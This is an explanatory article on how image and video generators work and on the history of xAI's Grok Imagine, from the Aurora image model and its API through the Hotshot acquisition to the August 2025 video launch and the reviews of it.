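# xAI's Grok Imagine: from the Aurora image model to version 1.0

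## How image and video generators work

Grok Imagine generates images and short videos. It is made by xAI, the artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, which also makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. People use Grok Imagine in the Grok apps, on X, or through an API, which lets developers call the model from their own software. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The company had been renamed SpaceXAI by October 2026, when Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Every release from the Aurora image model in December 2024 to Grok Imagine 1.0 in February 2026 came out under the name xAI.

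xAI has published no technical report on its video models. The general method is no secret, though. Rival developers have described theirs at length, and Ethan He, an engineer who worked on the Cosmos video model at NVIDIA before helping to build Grok Imagine, explained it in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*. He would not comment on how xAI in particular had gone about it, but called it "a quite standard process" and took his examples from Cosmos.

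### Pixels and latent space

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Most current generators are transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Transformers work on tokens, the units into which developers divide text, images or video. An operation called attention compares every token with every other. If each pixel were a token, a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would have a million tokens, and attention would require about a trillion comparisons in every layer of the network for every picture in the training set. Ethan He considered training on pure pixels possible in theory but impossible in practice because each image would need a million tokens.

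So developers compress the pixels first. They train one network, the encoder, to turn each patch of pixels into a short list of numbers (a vector), and another, the decoder, to turn the vectors back into pixels. The compressed form is called the latent space. In Ethan He's example, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels becomes one vector of 16 or 48 numbers, so the million-pixel picture yields about 3,900 tokens. The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the token count, so using 256 times fewer tokens means roughly 65,000 times fewer comparisons.

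The encoder compresses an image x, the decoder produces a reconstruction x̂, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖². The survey *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) notes that after this basic training, a point picked at random in the latent space often decodes to a meaningless image. This is a problem because a generator will later give the decoder vectors that never came from a real picture. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, therefore adds a penalty that pulls the vectors towards a smooth, bell-shaped distribution without holes. The compressed data must also be in a form that a model can learn from. Ethan He recalled that engineers have tried to use the compressed data of ordinary MP4 files as tokens and found it extremely hard to train a model on them.

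Compression loses some detail. *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025), the report on Alibaba's open video model, compares compressors on hair, faces, lettering and fast movement. The weaker ones blurred lips and distorted written characters. Even when the generator works well, the decoder can distort the lettering on a street sign.

Image generators can also work directly in pixel space, without a latent space. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that does this at resolutions up to 1,024. It still groups pixels into patches, which keeps the token count manageable.

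### Token by token, or out of noise

Two methods dominate the generating itself. An autoregressive model makes an image much as a chatbot makes a sentence, one token after another. The usual recipe needs a compressor with a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors. The compressor replaces each patch's vector with the nearest entry in the list, so that a picture becomes a grid of index numbers. The model then learns the probability of each index c given all the earlier ones:

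p(c) = p(c₁) · p(c₂ | c₁) · p(c₃ | c₁, c₂) · …

To make a new picture, the model samples the first index, then samples each later index based on those before it, until the grid is full. The decoder turns the grid into pixels.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. For training, developers take a clean latent image x, some random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and blend them:

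x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives the blend, the value of t and the text description, and learns to predict v = ε − x, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To generate, it begins at t = 1 with nothing but noise and moves against the predicted direction until t reaches 0. (This variant is called flow matching. Liu and colleagues use it, as does *Wan*; older diffusion models differ in how they add and remove the noise.)

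If the clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct v is −1.2. Subtracting t times v from 0.5 gives 0.8 again in one step. These models need many steps because the network has to guess v. At the start, countless pictures would fit the same noise and description, so the best guess is an average over all of them, and a single large step would produce a blur. Smaller steps let the network refine its guess as the picture takes shape. Ethan He said the usual number of steps was around 100 for flow matching and up to 1,000 for other diffusion models, before step distillation, a further round of training that teaches a model to work in a handful of steps.

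Autoregressive models are stable to train and can be conditioned on many kinds of input, according to Shirvani, but they generate tokens one at a time, which is slow, especially at high resolution. Diffusion models update the whole image at every step and have led in image quality. *D-AR* (2025), a paper that tries to combine the two methods, explains this lead by arguing that images, unlike text, are not naturally sequences of discrete symbols, and that diffusion handles continuous signals better.

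Many systems combine autoregression and diffusion. In the hybrids that *LightGen* (2025) describes, an autoregressive part gives fine control over individual tokens, and a diffusion part then refines the overall image. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a single network that produces text token by token and images by diffusion. There is also some evidence that autoregression is the better way to pretrain a diffusion model. In *Know, then Draw* (2026), researchers pretrained small models either autoregressively or by latent diffusion, then trained both in the same way to generate pixels by diffusion. The models pretrained autoregressively produced better pictures. However, the generators had only about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the two routes used different compressors, so the comparison does not isolate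 the effect of the pretraining method.

Whatever the method, a developer must also decide how much of the network to run for each token. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token. The layer's output for a token h is the sum of gᵢEᵢ(h), where Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is its score if it ranks among the top few, and zero otherwise. Experts with gᵢ = 0 don't need to run. HunyuanImage 3.0 has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one shared network that processes every token. About 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters are active at a time.

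Large language models now activate only 3 to 10 percent of their parameters per token, while most image generators still activate all of theirs. To find out why, Liu and colleagues increased the number of experts in an image generator from 256 to 1,024, which changed a standard measure of image quality by less than 1 percent. When they also aligned the generator's internal features with those of a separate network already trained to recognise images, the same increase improved the measure by 7 to 23 percent. They think experts have little to specialise in when the model has learned only to remove noise.

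### Why video is harder

A video is a sequence of still images, called frames, which must be consistent with each other as well as good individually. A coat must keep the same number of buttons from one frame to the next, and a thrown ball must follow a plausible path. Generators therefore make the frames of a clip together. In *Wan*, attention runs across the whole clip, so a token in the last frame can use information from one in the first.

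A video contains far more numbers than a single image. Wan's typical high-resolution training clip has 81 frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels, or nearly 75 million pixels for about five seconds of video at 16 frames a second. Because neighbouring frames are mostly alike, a compressor can shrink the video in time as well as space. Each position in the latent space usually represents a block eight pixels wide, eight pixels high and four frames long.

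For the Wan clip, the compressor treats the first frame separately, which lets the same network handle still images. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) describes two layers that each halve the number of time steps, so the other 80 frames become 20. That makes 21 positions in time, each with a grid of 160 by 90, which the transformer reduces to 80 by 45 by merging blocks of two by two. The result is 21 × 80 × 45 = 75,600 tokens, about one for every thousand pixels. Without compression across time there would be 291,600 tokens, and attention would need about fifteen times as much computation.

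Wan's 8 by 8 by 4 compression shrinks the data about 48-fold. It reduces the number of positions by a factor of 256, but each latent position holds 16 numbers, while a pixel holds three.

*Generative Cinematographer* (2026), a system for directing cameras and objects in generated scenes, still uses the Wan 2.1 compressor. Other developers compress video further. *Taming Diffusion Transformer for Efficient Mobile Video Generation in Seconds* (2025) lists 16 by 16 by 8 as an alternative, and *LTX-Video* (2025) goes to 32 by 32 by 8, which leaves its decoder to fill in much of the fine detail. Ethan He noted that compression across time also has a drawback for interactive uses, because if one latent step covers four frames, the model cannot react to a user between them.

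Even after all this, video takes a lot of computation. Ethan He put five seconds of video in Cosmos at 50,000 to 60,000 tokens, the same order of magnitude as the Wan figure, and the computation needed for attention grows faster than the length of the clip. This is one reason developers train an image model first. Another is that a diffusion model of this kind learns what words mean only from pictures or videos paired with descriptions, and training on a billion described images takes far less computation than training on a billion described videos. Another AI model writes most of these descriptions, since the title of an online video often has nothing to do with what it shows. Wan's training followed this order, from small still images to five-second clips at rising resolution.

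A model with native audio generates sound and picture together instead of adding a soundtrack afterwards, and must learn to match them moment by moment. The caption "a man slams a door" describes the whole clip, but the bang has to come when the door meets the frame, and speech has to match the lips. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), a report on a model of this type, lists speech from a character whose lips do not move as a common failure.

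### What to compare

Descriptions of video generators often cover clip length, resolution, audio, prompt following and motion. Clip length is the duration of one generated video in seconds. Multiplying it by the frame rate, the number of frames shown per second, gives the number of frames the model must produce, so a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second needs 240. Video at a low frame rate looks choppy. In *Seedance 1.0*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe training the predecessor of Seedance 1.5 pro at 12 frames a second, then switching to 24 in the last stage for smoother video.

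Resolution is the size of each frame in pixels. Labels such as 480p and 720p give the number of rows in the frame. A widescreen 720p frame is 1,280 by 720, or 921,600 pixels, and a widescreen 480p frame is about 853 by 480, or roughly 410,000 pixels. A 720p frame therefore has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 480p frame.

Users can start a clip in two ways. In text-to-video, they supply only a written description, the prompt, which some services rewrite before the model receives it. In image-to-video, they also supply a still picture, which the model must animate without changing its original appearance. The expert reviewers ByteDance engaged for Seedance 1.0 faulted Google's Veo 3 for sometimes changing the lighting or the texture of objects in the image, though they were testing a competitor's product.

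A video's length, its resolution and whether it has sound are easy to check from the file. Judges have to assess how well it follows the prompt and how good its motion is. They can be experts with a scoring guide or members of the public who vote between two clips in what is called an arena.

Prompt following is how closely the output matches the subjects, actions, style and camera movement the user asked for. *STRICT* (2025), a test of lettering in generated images, gives a simple example of failure in which the image model Recraft V3 produced text in the picture but added background elements that nobody had requested. Evaluators can choose how strictly to judge prompt following. For Seedance 1.5 pro, ByteDance moved from matching keywords to judging whether a clip serves the user's intention, and it allows the model to fill in details the prompt left open. An unrequested background might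 be acceptable under that standard.

Motion quality covers whether movement is natural, physically possible and appropriate to the scene. *MSVBench* (2026), a test for videos made of several shots, scores it from 1 to 5, with a 1 for a character who stands still instead of dancing. Smoothness alone is weak evidence of good motion. ByteDance's team observed that several leading models generate slow motion, which makes a clip look steadier but the action duller.

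## Aurora, the image model of December 2024

Grok could not make pictures until August 2024, when xAI launched Grok-2, a new version of the chatbot. The pictures came from FLUX.1, a model by the German start-up Black Forest Labs, with which xAI had partnered, as Fortune (2024) reported. The founders of Black Forest Labs had earlier worked on Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image models, and their company had raised 31 million dollars, according to heise's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*. Only people with a paid X account could use FLUX.1 in Grok.

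FLUX.1 is a latent diffusion model that Black Forest Labs trained with flow matching, according to *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Musk hinted that same August that xAI was developing its own image generator, which appeared four months later as Aurora.

### From December 7 to December 9

On Saturday, December 7, 2024, some users found a new entry, "Grok 2 + Aurora (beta)", in Grok's model menu. xAI employees announced it in posts on X early that day. The entry disappeared for some users a few hours later, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s X gains a new image generator, Aurora* (2024) reported. By Sunday afternoon, the menu listed "Grok 2 + Flux (beta)" instead, according to Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back* (2024).

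Reporters could only guess why xAI pulled Aurora. Engadget suspected that the model had gone public too early, and TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little while* (2024) treated the release as an accident. Tom's Guide's *xAI launches and then pulls Aurora image generator in Grok* (2024) suggested that the developers might want time to add safeguards, since the model produced convincing pictures of real people. A pure accident seems unlikely because employees announced the release, though their announcements may also have been early.

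It was also unclear at first whether Aurora was a new model or an adapted version of someone else's. Musk called it "our internal image generation system", which could have meant either. Tom's Guide pointed out that another generator, Mystic, was a heavily modified version of FLUX. One xAI employee said they had helped to fine-tune Aurora, but developers fine-tune their own models as well as other companies'.

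xAI answered most of this on Monday, December 9, in xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024). The company described Aurora as a new autoregressive model. FLUX.1 is a diffusion model, and fine-tuning it in the ordinary way would have produced another diffusion model. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024) likewise concluded that xAI had built it from the ground up.

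The announcement promised access immediately in "select countries" and within a week for all users. xAI did not name the countries, and Grok could not list them when a reporter asked it for Tech.co's *Musk Shows Off X’s New AI Aurora Image Generator…with Memes*. By December 11 everyone on X could use Aurora for free, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users* (2024). X had opened Grok to non-paying users only days before, with a limit of ten messages every two hours. Free users also had a daily limit of three images, although reports disagree on whether it applied to images they generated or uploaded.

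### One sequence of words and pictures

xAI described the design in a single sentence. Aurora is an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network, which the company trained "to predict the next token from interleaved text and image data".

Interleaved data works roughly as follows. A web page about a car might have a headline, a photograph, a paragraph and another photograph. Software turns the words into text tokens and the photographs into image tokens but keeps them in their original order, so that the page becomes one long sequence s₁, s₂, …, s_N. Training then reduces the loss

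L = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

which measures how badly the network predicted each token from those before it. If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The rule is the same for a piece of a word and a piece of a picture, so a single network can learn both.

A user's prompt is the beginning of a sequence, which the network continues with image tokens. At each step it can use the full prompt and all of the picture so far. xAI has not said how many tokens Aurora needs for a picture. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as in Ethan He's example, an image of 1,024 by 768 pixels would have 64 × 48 = 3,072 tokens.

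xAI said that Aurora was good at lettering, and the design gives some reason to expect it. Photographs of shop signs, posters and book covers often appear online beside text that contains the same words. A network can reduce its loss by using the spelling in the text to predict the shapes in the picture.

But autoregressive image models usually work row by row from the top, and this is an awkward way to write. If the letters on a sign are 64 pixels tall, each covers about four rows of patches. The network produces the top quarter of every letter before it starts on the second quarter of any, so it has to get the spacing of the whole word right straight away. It also cannot go back to repair a bad letter, whereas a diffusion model can adjust the whole word at every step. (xAI has not said in what order Aurora generates its tokens.)

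Logos are a slightly different problem. A logo is a fixed design, so it must have appeared often enough in the training data, preferably near the brand's name, for the network to reproduce it. The same is true of the "real-world entities" that xAI also listed as a strength, such as the Cybertruck, the angular pickup made by Musk's car company Tesla. Training on a huge amount of web data should help with both.

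Following instructions depends partly on understanding language. To draw a red cube to the left of a blue ball, a network has to match each colour to the right object and place the cube on the left. Training to predict text ought to help with that. The mixture of experts might help too, because the router can send text tokens and image tokens to different experts, though xAI has not said whether Aurora's router did so.

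Editing works the same way and needs no separate model. The sequence starts with the tokens of the user's picture, followed by an instruction, and the network continues it with a new picture. In xAI's example, the picture was of a cat and the instruction was "Make the cat anime style".

The drawback is that the network regenerates the whole picture, including the parts the user wanted to keep. If a user asks for a change to one small corner of a 3,072-token picture, and the network reproduces each of the other tokens correctly 99 percent of the time, about 30 would still come out different. Some of those might be in a face. An editing tool can avoid this by copying the untouched areas from the original, but xAI has not said whether Aurora did so.

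xAI also did not say how many parameters or experts Aurora had, or how the model turned pictures into tokens and back. Tencent published all of this for HunyuanImage 3.0. xAI described the training data only as "billions of examples from the internet" and named no websites or collections. An example could be one photograph with a caption or a long article with twenty, so even the number of images is unknown. xAI published no evaluations either. Alex Volkov, who hosts the AI podcast ThursdAI, summed up the Saturday release as "no evals or details, just, here you go, use the thing", and Monday's announcement added only a few details.

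### Chosen examples and outside tests

xAI published sample images from Aurora rather than test results. A gallery of 18 included some subjects that image generators often get wrong, such as a close-up of a guitarist's hand and a comic with a full sentence in a speech bubble. xAI also showed Aurora's output beside that of Google's Imagen 3, FLUX.1 Pro, Ideogram 2.0 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Tech.co listed some of the prompts, which asked for a Cybertruck under an aurora, stars in a galaxy that spell "Grok", a woman in a floral dress among glowing stones, and the inventor Nikola Tesla in a VR headset.

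Comparisons like these prove very little because xAI chose them. If Aurora were only as good as each of its four rivals, it would still make the best of the five pictures for about one prompt in five. A team that tried 20 prompts could expect four wins, enough for a blog post, and would have a 99 percent chance of at least one. Generating several pictures per prompt and keeping the best would improve the odds further. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but it did not say how it had picked the prompts or the pictures. Tech.co thought that some of the prompts looked deliberately chosen to suit Aurora. The newsletter Data Phoenix called the gallery "curated" but still accepted it as verification of xAI's claims, which seems too lenient.

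Some of the comparisons showed differences in content rules, not image quality. xAI placed Aurora's picture of Elon Musk next to refusals from Imagen 3 and DALL-E 3. Aurora's rules were loose, and either of the other models might have drawn Musk well if Google or OpenAI had allowed it.

The choice of FLUX model is also odd. xAI compared Aurora with FLUX.1 Pro, but according to Tom's Guide, Grok was by then using a newer version, FLUX 1.1 Pro. xAI's examples therefore did not show existing Grok users whether Aurora was better than the model it was about to replace.

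Google ran a more informative test of an update to its own model that same month. *Imagen 3* (2024) describes how people compared pictures side by side and judged overall preference, visual quality and match to the prompt. The prompts came from GenAI-Bench, an existing collection, so Google could not pick ones that favored its model. The researchers first compared each new model with the previous version of Imagen 3, then with the four models ranked just above it and the four just below. They turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess, and the updated Imagen 3 came first on all three measures. Google was judging its own product, but it used a set method and published it. The rivals included FLUX 1.1 Pro and Ideogram 2.0, but not Aurora.

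Reviews of Aurora were mixed. TechCrunch found that it seemed to excel at photorealism, including landscapes and still lifes, but also saw users' pictures with merged objects or people without fingers. Tom's Guide thought the output was almost indistinguishable from real photographs and put Aurora on a par with Mystic and another generator, Recraft. TechRadar noticed limbs of the wrong length and faces without pores. PetaPixel, a photography site, tried Aurora after the full release with prompts such as a photographer underwater. It found that Aurora had trouble with hands and details and that all its pictures had an "uncanny feel", but still called it an impressive tool.

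TestingCatalog's *Aurora debuts in Grok, temporarily pulled after first rollout* has the most useful comparison, because it compares Aurora with FLUX, the model it replaced. Aurora did about as well as FLUX, slightly better or worse depending on the prompt. All of these reviewers relied on a few prompts or on pictures that users chose to post, so small differences between their findings mean nothing. Still, the reviews don't show the clear lead over FLUX that xAI's examples suggested. xAI had another reason to switch, since having its own model made Grok less dependent on a supplier.

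More systematic evidence is hard to find. xAI published no arena score for Aurora, and the early reviewers did not cite one. *IMAGINE-E* (2025), a benchmark with detailed and difficult tasks, singled out FLUX.1 and Ideogram 2.0 for exceptional performance, so at least two of the models in xAI's comparison were strong. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which is also autoregressive, led the image arena of the testing company Artificial Analysis in 2025. The general method could evidently produce a leading model, but this is not evidence of Aurora's own quality. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 is fourth on a later version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, but that model came out in August 2026, 20 months after Aurora.

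### The developer API

xAI wrote in its December announcement that Aurora could already take pictures as input and that users on X would get this ability "soon". xAI's image API for developers accepted only text when it opened on March 19, 2025, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*.

The model in the API was named grok-2-image-1212. xAI called it only "the image generation model" in its log entry, but it was very probably Aurora. Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI expands developer tools with groundbreaking image generation API* (2025) traced the new service to Aurora's introduction and noted that xAI had previously left image generation to Black Forest Labs. The number in the name is also consistent with this. It presumably stands for December 12, three days after xAI announced Aurora, and xAI had released two other models with "1212" in their names on December 14, 2024.

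xAI charged 7 cents per image. Business Today reported that FLUX cost 5 cents through its own API, Google's Imagen 3 cost 3 cents and Ideogram cost 8 cents. Developers could request up to ten images at a time and send five requests a second. The images came as JPEG files.

Developers could not set the quality, size or style of an image, according to Apidog's *Image Generations*, an April 2025 copy of xAI's guide. AI SDK's *xAI Grok Provider*, the documentation of a programming toolkit, gives the default size as 1,024 by 768 pixels. The model evidently produced other sizes too, since *Grok 2 Image*, published by the reseller AI/ML API, includes an upright picture of 720 by 960 pixels generated from a request for a Tyrannosaurus on a sun lounger.

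A chat model rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. In the guide's example, "A cat in a tree" becomes a description of a 3D render of a gray cat with green eyes on a thick branch in a suburban backyard, with slightly ruffled fur and a few clouds in the sky. A user who wanted a photograph of a black cat would not get one, even if the image model followed the rewritten prompt exactly. Testing prompt following through this API therefore meant testing both models together. The API returned the rewritten prompt, so a tester could check which model had made the error.

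### Did xAI withdraw Aurora in May 2025?

In August 2025, the trade publication ETCentric reported in *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* that Grok Imagine replaced Aurora, "which was retired in May following a string of offensive posts". The article gives no source for this. The reason is also puzzling, since "offensive posts" sounds more like a complaint about the chatbot's text than about its pictures.

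xAI's own release notes do not support the claim. For May 2025 they list two additions to the API, live search and cheaper repeated prompts, and no retirement. That is weak evidence, however, because the notes are incomplete. They also leave out the retirement of eight models on May 15, 2026, which the company announced on a separate page, xAI's *Migration Guides*. The image model, grok-2-image, is not among those eight, but it could have gone earlier or stayed on longer.

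The reseller's documentation is better evidence. AI/ML API described grok-2-image as xAI's flagship image model "as of summer 2025", which would be odd if xAI had withdrawn it in May. The API model probably outlasted its reported retirement. ETCentric may have meant the Grok apps, or only the name. According to Tech.co, Musk had suggested in December 2024 that the name Aurora would disappear and the image generator would become part of Grok. If the name did disappear from the apps, an outsider could easily have mistaken that for the end of the model.

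The actual end date is unknown. On January 28, 2026, xAI added video and "a revamped Image Generation" to the API, according to its release notes. Puter, another reseller, no longer offers Grok 2 Image. xAI's current image model, *grok-imagine-image-2.0*, accepts pictures as well as text. Developers pay one cent for each picture they send and at least 4 cents for each image the model generates.

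## From still images to the first Grok Imagine, March to September 2025

Aurora could make only still pictures. In January 2025 Musk reportedly said that xAI would release a video model within a few months, and on March 17 the company bought Hotshot, a San Francisco start-up that had built three video models in two years. Hotshot's chief executive, Aakash Sastry, announced the sale on X without giving a price, according to SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025). Hotshot closed its own video service and let users download their clips until the end of March, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI buys AI video generation startup Hotshot*.

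### Hotshot's three models

Sastry, John Mullan and Duncan Crawbuck founded Hotshot in 2023 and began with an app for making and editing photos, VentureBeat reported. Their first video model, Hotshot-XL, made one-second clips at eight frames a second. Hotshot describes it as a text-to-GIF model that works alongside the image model Stable Diffusion XL. The second, Act One, made three-second clips at the same frame rate. The third, also named Hotshot, came out in August 2024 and made clips of up to ten seconds at 1,280 by 720 pixels.

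The first model had to keep only 8 frames consistent with each other, and the second only 24. A ten-second video has 80 frames even at the old rate of 8 frames per second.

For the third model, the team collected 600 million video clips and a billion images, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hotshot debuts new AI model for generating video clips* (2024). It trained the model on both together because public images are far more plentiful than public video. The four engineers could not caption every clip by hand, and existing captioning models did not meet their requirements, so they trained one further on 300,000 clips with handwritten captions. The work took a couple of weeks.

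Hotshot had also built a captioner for Act One. According to its page on that model, public collections often came with generic captions, and models trained on them did not learn to depict many of the people, places and characters that users wanted to see. If every caption for a video of the Eiffel Tower says "a tall metal tower", a model cannot learn to connect the name with the shape. Hotshot wanted its captions to include the actions, well-known names and everyday wording that people tend to use in prompts.

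The team also trained its own autoencoder to compress the video. Training the generator then took four months on several thousand Nvidia H100 chips. (VentureBeat quotes the team's own paper as saying that H100s "fail regularly", though SiliconANGLE's report on the sale gives the older A100.) To save memory, the engineers stored many of their files in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number instead of 32, which makes it less precise. They also did some calculations in advance.

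The result was respectable for such a small team. When VentureBeat asked for a unicorn riding through Paris, Grok Imagine produced a fairly convincing horse instead. VentureBeat also found the video less detailed than that of some competitors.

### What xAI took from Hotshot

Sastry wrote that the team would continue its work using Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis (Maginative, 2025). Colossus had 200,000 Nvidia chips at the time, so Hotshot's engineers could expect far more computing power than before.

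xAI has not said how much of Hotshot's work it used in Grok Imagine. It has not disclosed whether the network, the captioner or the 600 million clips were reused in the first version, or in the in-house model it was then building and released as version 0.9.

xAI probably didn't reuse Hotshot's last model unchanged, because it differed from the first Grok Imagine. Hotshot's model made clips directly from text, and in November 2024 the company had added a way to steer the output with an uploaded video. The first Grok Imagine always began with a still picture and made shorter clips. xAI could have adapted Hotshot's model and cut it down for speed, but it also had time to train a new one. About four and a half months passed between the purchase and the announcement of Grok Imagine, slightly longer than Hotshot had needed to train its model on a much smaller cluster.

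### The launch

At the end of July 2025, the official Grok account on X announced Imagine, a feature that would make six-second videos with sound. xAI planned to release it in October, but some employees and subscribers already had access, as Burga (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos*.

Most subscribers got access before October. Nigam (2025), in *Elon Musk makes Grok imagine free worldwide*, dates the launch for paying users to July 28, while Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) gives August 4. The earlier date probably refers to the first testers. Schwartz (2025), in *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*, reports that the August release was for people who paid $30 a month for SuperGrok or $35 for X's Premium+ plan. Cyber Daily's *Grok's new AI image generator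 can make NSFW content* (2025) adds that it was on iOS. Some of these subscribers had to join a waitlist at first.

On August 7, X's own account posted that the tool was "now free for everyone in the Grok app" (reproduced in *xAI Grok Imagine is now free for all users*, Çıtak, 2025). *xAI makes Grok Imagine video generator free for everyone* (Hall, 2025) reported that it also worked on Android by then. "Everyone" may have meant everyone in the United States, since Social Media Today reported that Musk had announced free use for American users, for a limited time, and he did not announce free access worldwide until August 16. The restriction to the United States may not have been strict, since *Grok 4 Goes Free, Brings Its Viral Photo-to-Video Feature to All* (iPhone in Canada, 2025) presented the tool as free on August 11 without mentioning any restriction by country.

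Musk called the release an early beta and said an improved build would arrive every few days. Two reviewers who tried Grok Imagine a week apart may therefore have used different software. The number 0.1 came later, when xAI released version 0.9 in October and reports such as LatestLY's *Grok Imagine V0.9 Released* called the earlier version v0.1.

Musk reported 14 million generated images one day in early August and more than 20 million the next. Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, gives the total as 34 million under a heading about "millions of clips", but Musk had counted images. Each prompt produced several images, many of which were never made into videos.

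### From a prompt to a clip

Grok Imagine made videos from still pictures that it had first generated from a prompt. A user typed or spoke the prompt, chose one of the resulting pictures, and pressed "make video" to animate it. Some launch reports called it a text-to-video tool, but Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* confirms that it would not make a video from text alone.

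Users could also skip the first step and upload their own picture. In the X app, they could press and hold an image in a post or use the new "Make video with Grok" option. Four presets controlled the animation: Normal, Fun, Custom and Spicy, which allowed partial nudity. Users could also add an instruction for the video. On August 7, Musk posted a clip made by adding the words "Turn around" to a source picture, which required the model to generate the side of the scene that the picture did not show (Gizmodo, 2025).

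Making the still first lets the user reject bad compositions before generating a clip, which takes far more computation than a picture. The video model also gets the subject, lighting and style from the picture, so it has to generate only the movement.

However, a still shows only one moment. If the prompt describes three events in a row, the picture can show at most one, and the video model has to generate the others. The model also has to add anything needed later that is missing from the chosen picture.

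xAI did not say which model drew the stills. Nigam's article credits "Aurora's autoregressive architecture", but it also lists access for developers among the features, and xAI added video to its API only in January 2026. Tech Dev Notes, a site that follows xAI's products, reported that images appeared in "split seconds". If a picture needed about 3,000 tokens, as in the earlier estimate for Aurora, an autoregressive model would have to produce some 6,000 tokens a second to finish one in half a second. That is very fast for a model that generates tokens one at a time. xAI may have used a different model, or a version of Aurora with far fewer tokens per picture.

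### Length, resolution and sound

In August, users got six-second clips, not the 15-second ones some outlets reported. The Grok account gave the six-second length in July, Schwartz gave it at the August release, and Madan (2025), in *Grok Imagine*, reported it alongside a hands-on test. Tom's Guide and Cyber Daily wrote that the tool made 15-second videos, although the Musk demonstration that Cyber Daily described was a six-second clip. Dogra (2025), in *For Limited Time, Make Free AI Videos With Grok Imagine*, gave a range of 6 to 15 seconds but explicitly declined to repeat Madan's tests. In the autumn, IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips* presented the longer clips as a new feature.

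Clips on Vine, the looping-video app that Twitter had shut down years before, were also six seconds long. Schwartz reported that Grok Imagine's clips looped as well and that Musk encouraged people to think of the tool as "AI Vine".

The resolution is harder to establish because xAI did not announce one. The best clue is a February 2026 post, quoted by Social Media Today (2026), in which xAI wrote that version 1.0 "unlocks 10-second videos, 720p resolution". If 720p was new then, the first version presumably produced something smaller. The next common size down is 480p, but that is only a reasonable guess. Madan praised the "HD quality" of one clip, and HD normally means 720p or more, but this was an impression, not a measurement.

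The August release of Grok Imagine made clips with sound. Schwartz described the sound as synced, and Madan heard noises like two monkeys bickering in a clip of two monkeys. ETCentric reported that the tool generated sound effects and background music but no dialogue. CometAPI (2025), a company that resells access to AI models, wrote in October that earlier versions had made silent clips or needed separate audio tools. The claim about silent clips is wrong for the August release.

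Earlier builds may have been silent. On August 2 the Grok account replied to one of Musk's videos that it was "excited for the audio iteration update", which would be consistent with sound being added or improved in the first days of August. This is weak evidence, since the chatbot writes many of that account's replies.

The presence of sound also does not mean that the first version had native audio, because a developer can use a second model to add suitable sounds to a finished clip. xAI did not say which method it used. CometAPI's mention of separate audio tools might be a garbled account of a second model. Madan found the sounds generic and thought that they did not quite blend with the picture, as one might expect if a second model had added them, though a weak native-audio model could produce the same result.

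### Prompts, motion and speed

Madan tried three prompts in early August, when the tool was still limited to paying users. The first was for an advertisement in which a woman in a retro restaurant picks up a lipstick shaped like a metallic pen, puts it on and smiles, with the product's name on screen at the end. The video focused on the lipstick, as requested, and every word was spelled correctly. But the model struggled to show her applying it. That movement is difficult to generate because the lipstick has to stay in contact with lips that change shape, and the color has to appear only where the lipstick has touched.

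The second prompt described a monkey typing furiously on a laptop, a second monkey asking it to come outside, and the first one refusing because AI agents are coming to take its job. Several of the stills had misspelled text, and none contained everything in the prompt. After looking through many of them, Madan settled for one with correct spelling and a similar mood, which made a funny clip. The image model had failed to follow the prompt before the video model was used. Choosing among stills can hide such failures, since a viewer of the final clip would see only correct text.

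The third was a film scene. A girl runs through a dark alley as the camera follows from above. It begins to rain, she slips, and she looks back in fear, and the scene ends on her face. The clip began with the right mood and camera angle, then got worse. Madan suspected that the prompt contained too many requests. Another likely cause is that the model started from a finished picture and had to generate more new content as the girl moved away from it. The sound effects suited the scene well, in contrast to Madan's overall verdict on the audio.

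Three prompts are too few to show how often such faults occurred. Madan did not discuss skin and wrote little about faces beyond the failed lipstick. According to Ticong, reporters who asked for celebrities got photorealistic likenesses, so the tool could at least produce a recognizable face. None of these reviewers measured whether the face stayed recognizable while the person moved.

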